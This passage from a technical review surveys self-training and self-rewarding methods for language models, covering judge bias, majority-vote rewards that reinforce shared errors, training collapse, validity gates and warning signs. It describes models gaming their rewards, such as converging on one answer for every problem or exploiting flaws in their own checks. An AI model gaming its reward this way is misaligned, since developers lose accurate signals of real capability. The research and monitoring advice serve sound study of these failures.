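3. The current model grades each answer three times, and the average becomes its score.
4. The best and worst answers form a pair, and the model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimisation.

| | Human answers only | With grading examples | After one round | After two rounds |
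|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 50.7 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

In early 2024, the win rate doubled in two rounds. The answers also more than doubled in length, and GPT-4, the judge, may have favoured longer ones. In a blind comparison on 50 requests, the researchers also preferred the later models, so GPT-4's preferences don't fully explain the gain.

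The evidence that the model learned to grade through self-training is weaker. Its agreement with human rankings rose by 16.6 points, but 13.6 of those came from the grading examples, which depended on human rankings, and the other 3.0 came from two rounds of self-training. The loop also relied on an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, which compared saved versions to determine when to stop training.

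Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually, but they tested only one setting and stopped after these two rounds. Mathematics scores fell slightly during self-training. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes such methods as poor at mathematics. It also mentions a later variant in which the model judges its own judgements.

### When the grader gets worse

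*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of bias in model judges, which can favour longer answers, their own writing or an answer in a particular position. The preference for their own writing can matter even when the model wrote every candidate, because a judge that prefers its most typical answers would still strengthen the model's existing habits.

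Zhu and colleagues tested how many grading errors a self-training loop can tolerate. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own verdicts about whether its answers were safe, and used GPT-5 as an outside judge. At the start, GPT-5 approved 89.9% of the answers and agreed with 84.8% of the verdicts. The researchers then reversed some of the correct verdicts and trained for three rounds.

| Verdicts that agreed with GPT-5 at the start | Change in approved answers after three rounds |
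|---|---|
| 84.8% (none reversed) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

A drop of about eight points in the judge's initial accuracy was enough to turn a gain into a loss. The threshold was different for a smaller Llama model, so 80% isn't a safe minimum for all models.

Most of the damage came from the judge changing during training. The researchers repeated the experiment with a judge whose weights stayed fixed, so it could still be wrong but the model's updates couldn't make it worse. When agreement started at 72.1%, the first update did little harm with either judge. Over the next two rounds, the share of approved answers fell by another 12.8 points with the changing judge but only 0.1 with the fixed one. When agreement started at 17.0%, the further losses were 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 with the fixed one.

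Training the judge separately doesn't guarantee good labels either. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver, using pairs of answers for which the method assumes a winner. In one kind of pair, it assumes that an answer built by splitting the task into parts beats an ordinary answer. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the two, it preferred the supposed winner only 21.1% of the time in the first round and less than half the time in the next two. These labels became reliable once the solver could handle the parts. The judge also improved on an independent benchmark, so a judge can learn from such a loop despite some bad early labels.

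### How agreement can strengthen an error

For problems with short answers, a loop can reward agreement and skip the grading. Suppose a model answers a problem 16 times, with five correct answers that agree and 11 wrong ones that share the same error. A self-consistency reward can give each answer the share of the group that agrees with it:

correct answer: 5/16 ≈ 0.31,

wrong answer: 11/16 ≈ 0.69.

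The group average is (5 × 0.31 + 11 × 0.69) / 16 ≈ 0.57. The correct answers score below this average and the wrong ones above it, so training strengthens the error. GRPO divides each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation, about 0.17, which gives each correct answer an advantage of −1.48 and each wrong one +0.67. A program that checked the answers against the right one would produce the same two numbers with the signs reversed.

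If training continues until all 16 answers contain the error, the average reward rises from 0.57 to 1 while accuracy falls from 31% to zero. Every answer then earns the same reward, so further training on the problem can't correct the error. A human label could prevent this, as R-Few's anchor questions show.

If the model had instead made 11 different errors, each wrong answer would earn only 0.06, the group average would be 0.14, and training would favour the correct answer. Rewarding agreement therefore helps when errors are scattered but reinforces a mistake that the model makes often.

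He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse a common version of this reward, which is 1 for an answer that matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. They prove that if the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. With a KL penalty of strength β, a fully trained update multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(1/β). In the example above, β = 1 would raise the wrong answer's probability from 69% to 86% after one such update and 94% after two. Actual updates are much smaller but move the probability in the same direction.

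This is the sharpening described earlier, except that a vote replaces the model's rating. He and colleagues observed it directly by training a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. On the other three, training corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

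### Why early gains can disappear

The model's majority answer is right on some problems in a large set and wrong on others, so training on it can help at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes from 32 answers per problem and compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on the correct answers. They trained on three collections of human-written problems and tested on separate competition questions.

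With each training collection, the model trained on votes peaked at about twice the starting model's score. With MATH and old AIME competition papers, its peak essentially matched the results of training on correct answers. With the harder DAPO collection, it reached about 75% of the final performance of labelled training, but its accuracy began to fall somewhere between 400 and 600 steps while the labelled run kept improving. Training on MATH for more than two passes eventually led to a similar collapse.

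After the collapse, the model produced nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that always giving one answer earns the full reward, because the model's answers then always match each other, whatever the problem is.

Three changes helped:

- Early stopping: a labelled 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find a stopping point close to the best one for all the other tests.
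- Fixed labels: votes collected once from the starting model kept training stable, with about the same performance as votes updated during training.
- Easier problems: training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse and came close to labelled training on the full set. The frequency of the majority answer could identify these problems without any labels.

Fixed labels work, which is consistent with the results from a fixed judge. If the labels can't change as the model trains, the model can no longer earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

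He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards based on agreement or confidence, and varied four training settings. Nearly every version eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

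Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, while training on 512 or more did. With 32 problems, the model's answers to each problem soon agree, so the reward has little further effect. The researchers also chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. Surprisingly, training on those wrong answers still improved scores on two competition tests.

The model may have learned from these labels to present answers properly or to use its existing skills more consistently, but it can't have learned correct solutions from them. Early benchmark gains from self-training are therefore poor evidence that the model's own labels were correct.

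Self-judging worked better for He and colleagues, who used a task where checking was much easier than answering. In the Countdown puzzle, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, then checks whether its own expression equals the target. The model at first exploited errors in its checking, but the checks later became more accurate and its real performance kept rising. The paper classes this as an external reward, although the model still judges itself. The result may depend on how easy the arithmetic is to check.

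### R-Zero's labels over three rounds

A proposer can make majority votes less reliable by writing harder problems. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of R-Zero's majority-vote labels fell from 79% to 63%. Label accuracy in VisPlay, a similar method for questions about images, fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

R-Zero rewards questions on which the solver's answers disagree, which are also the questions where its vote is least reliable. If the solver improves more slowly than the questions get harder, label accuracy falls. Faulty questions make this worse because they may have no correct answer.

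The main benchmark results didn't reveal the problem, because Qwen3-4B's scores were still rising after three rounds. R-Zero (Huang and colleagues) reports that smaller models started to decline sooner. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round, while one with four billion peaked after the third. Larger models may give correct majority answers for longer, but the scores can't separate this from other effects of size.

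Label accuracy can rise instead of falling, as it did over three rounds in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which starts with easy problems and gradually selects harder ones from an unlabelled pool. This agrees with the results on the easiest third of DAPO, and suggests that a training loop should raise difficulty only as fast as the solver's accuracy allows.

### A gate before the reward

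*Survive or Collapse* tests whether it matters more which problems enter training or how the loop rewards answers. The experiments use a loop much like Absolute Zero's, limited to problems where the solver predicts a program's output. Qwen3-4B-Base both proposes and solves the problems, with 16 attempts to solve each one.

The gate runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs work and give the same output. With the gate off, any response in a readable format can enter the training pool. The solver's reward is based either on whether its answer matches Python's output or on the agreement share from the example above. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails, and failure is measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer claimed.

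A second task replaces Python with a small artificial language of 15 operations on whole numbers. The model has not seen this language before, and every valid expression has exactly one output. If training also collapses here, quirks of Python can't be the only cause.

The table shows the accuracy of seven of the eight combinations. It leaves out a gated loop with a grounded solver and an ungrounded proposer.

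| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Python or interpreter | Python or interpreter | 71% | 61% |
| On | Python or interpreter | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Python or interpreter | Python or interpreter | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claimed output | Python or interpreter | 0.6% | 58% |
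| Off | Python or interpreter | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every gated run improved greatly and every ungated run collapsed. With the gate on, replacing the grounded solver reward with agreement lowered performance by only four points. The gate presumably helps by removing problems with no definite answer, where the model's answers can agree only by converging on something arbitrary.

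Even a grounded reward failed without the gate. The proposer wrote programs whose output could change between runs, for example because Python may list the members of a set in a different order. Matching the output of one run of such a program is a poor test of whether the solver reasoned well. That explains why the solver stopped learning, but not why its accuracy fell from 14% to almost zero. The reward probably encouraged some wrong behaviour that the researchers didn't identify.

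Even with the gate on, learning slowed after about 160 steps and stalled after about 440. By then, fewer than 1% of new proposals entered the pool, mainly because few had a suitable difficulty.

### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

The paper concludes that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. The Python results support this, but the results from the small language fit it less well. There, a grounded reward was enough to prevent collapse without the gate. Runs with a grounded solver stayed near the starting score, at 50% and 58%, while runs that rewarded agreement fell to 38% and 18%.

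The researchers respond that the small language is itself a gate, since an expression can't have two different outputs. But that didn't protect the runs that rewarded agreement, probably because the ungated pool still contained expressions with no output, such as a division by zero. A grounded reward gives every answer to such a problem a score of zero, so the solver learns nothing from it. An agreement reward instead trains the solver to settle on an arbitrary answer.

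The gains in the small language are also uncertain. Each final test had 150 problems, which gives a standard error of about four points. The gated scores of 60% to 63% are therefore hard to distinguish from the 58% of one ungated run, but the drop to 18% is far too large to be chance.

The gate itself runs code, so Python had tested every problem even in the gated run where neither role's reward used Python's output. These results show that an outside check on the problems can make up for the lack of one on the answers, at least when each problem has a single output, but not that a model can safely rely on its own judgement alone.

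A request for advice or a speech draft can't be checked by running a program twice. R-Zero's agreement filter doesn't solve this, because it lowered the share of valid questions. R-Quest's learned gate did better. Its solver judges each question nine times, and the gate rejects the question if the solver finds a flaw in most of those attempts. Li and colleagues penalised the solver in training for rejecting valid questions. A gate can therefore work without running code, but this one depended on GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, and the questions were still mathematical.

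Even a perfect validity gate would admit useless problems, such as the convoluted but provable theorems that SGS produced without its guide.

*Survive or Collapse* also reports a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". When the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, training on Python collapsed faster with a grounded proposer than with an ungrounded one. The researchers suggest that the grounded proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on shared wrong answers. Elsewhere they say that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems, which would suggest that cleaner programs make it harder. In the small language, the run with the grounded proposer also finished with higher accuracy than the run with the ungrounded one, 38% against 18%. The paradox may therefore be specific to the Python task, or to these runs.

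### Which warning signs appear first?

In *Survive or Collapse*, the earliest sign of collapse was a wider gap between reward and accuracy. The researchers let a varying share of failed programs through the gate, in runs where neither role's reward used Python. With none let through, the solver's agreement reward was 0.16 above its true accuracy on the training problems. With 5% let through, the gap was 0.44, but accuracy on new problems of the same kind was only slightly lower, at 66.8% compared with 67.4%. Accuracy on the new problems was still 65.1% with 20% let through, but fell to 0.4% with 40%.

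These percentages are shares of the rejected programs, not of the training data. If half of all proposals fail and 5% of those leak through, they make up about 5% of the admitted problems. If nine in ten fail, the same leakage rate brings their share to 31%. The admitted data can therefore get much worse as the proposer gets worse, even if the gate's error rate stays constant, so developers should also track how many proposals the gate rejects.

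A small leak may also do more harm than the first experiment suggests. When the researchers trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed 5% leakage, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, versus 68.6% when the gate stayed strict throughout. Oddly, this later leak did more damage than one present from the start, perhaps partly because of chance differences between runs. Either way, a good final score from a single run is weak evidence that a leak is safe.

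Measuring the gap requires correct answers for only a sample of problems. With 200 checked answers, the margin of error on accuracy is about seven points, small enough to detect a change as large as the one from 0.16 to 0.44. The sample should include new problems from each round, because a fixed set wouldn't reveal unreliable labels on a proposer's newer questions. In R-Zero, the labels were already getting worse while benchmark scores were improving.

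For open-ended answers, developers can compare the model's grades with those from people or a separate judge. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the model's agreement with GPT-5 broadly rose and fell with the quality of its answers. It is important to compare grades only on the model's newest answers, because a judge may still be accurate on old examples while misjudging what the model now writes.

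Some signs that training is failing can be detected without labels. In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped as accuracy collapsed. Other signs are a sudden change in answer length, heavy repetition, and the same final answer to unrelated problems. These are easy to monitor but may appear only after the model has started to get worse. Rising agreement among the model's answers to the same problem is ambiguous on its own, because agreement also rises when the model is learning the right answers.

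A broad benchmark average can take longer to show the failure. At 40% leakage, the model in *Survive or Collapse* could no longer predict the output of new programs, but its average across a mixed set of coding tests was 32.9%, slightly above the 31.3% before training.
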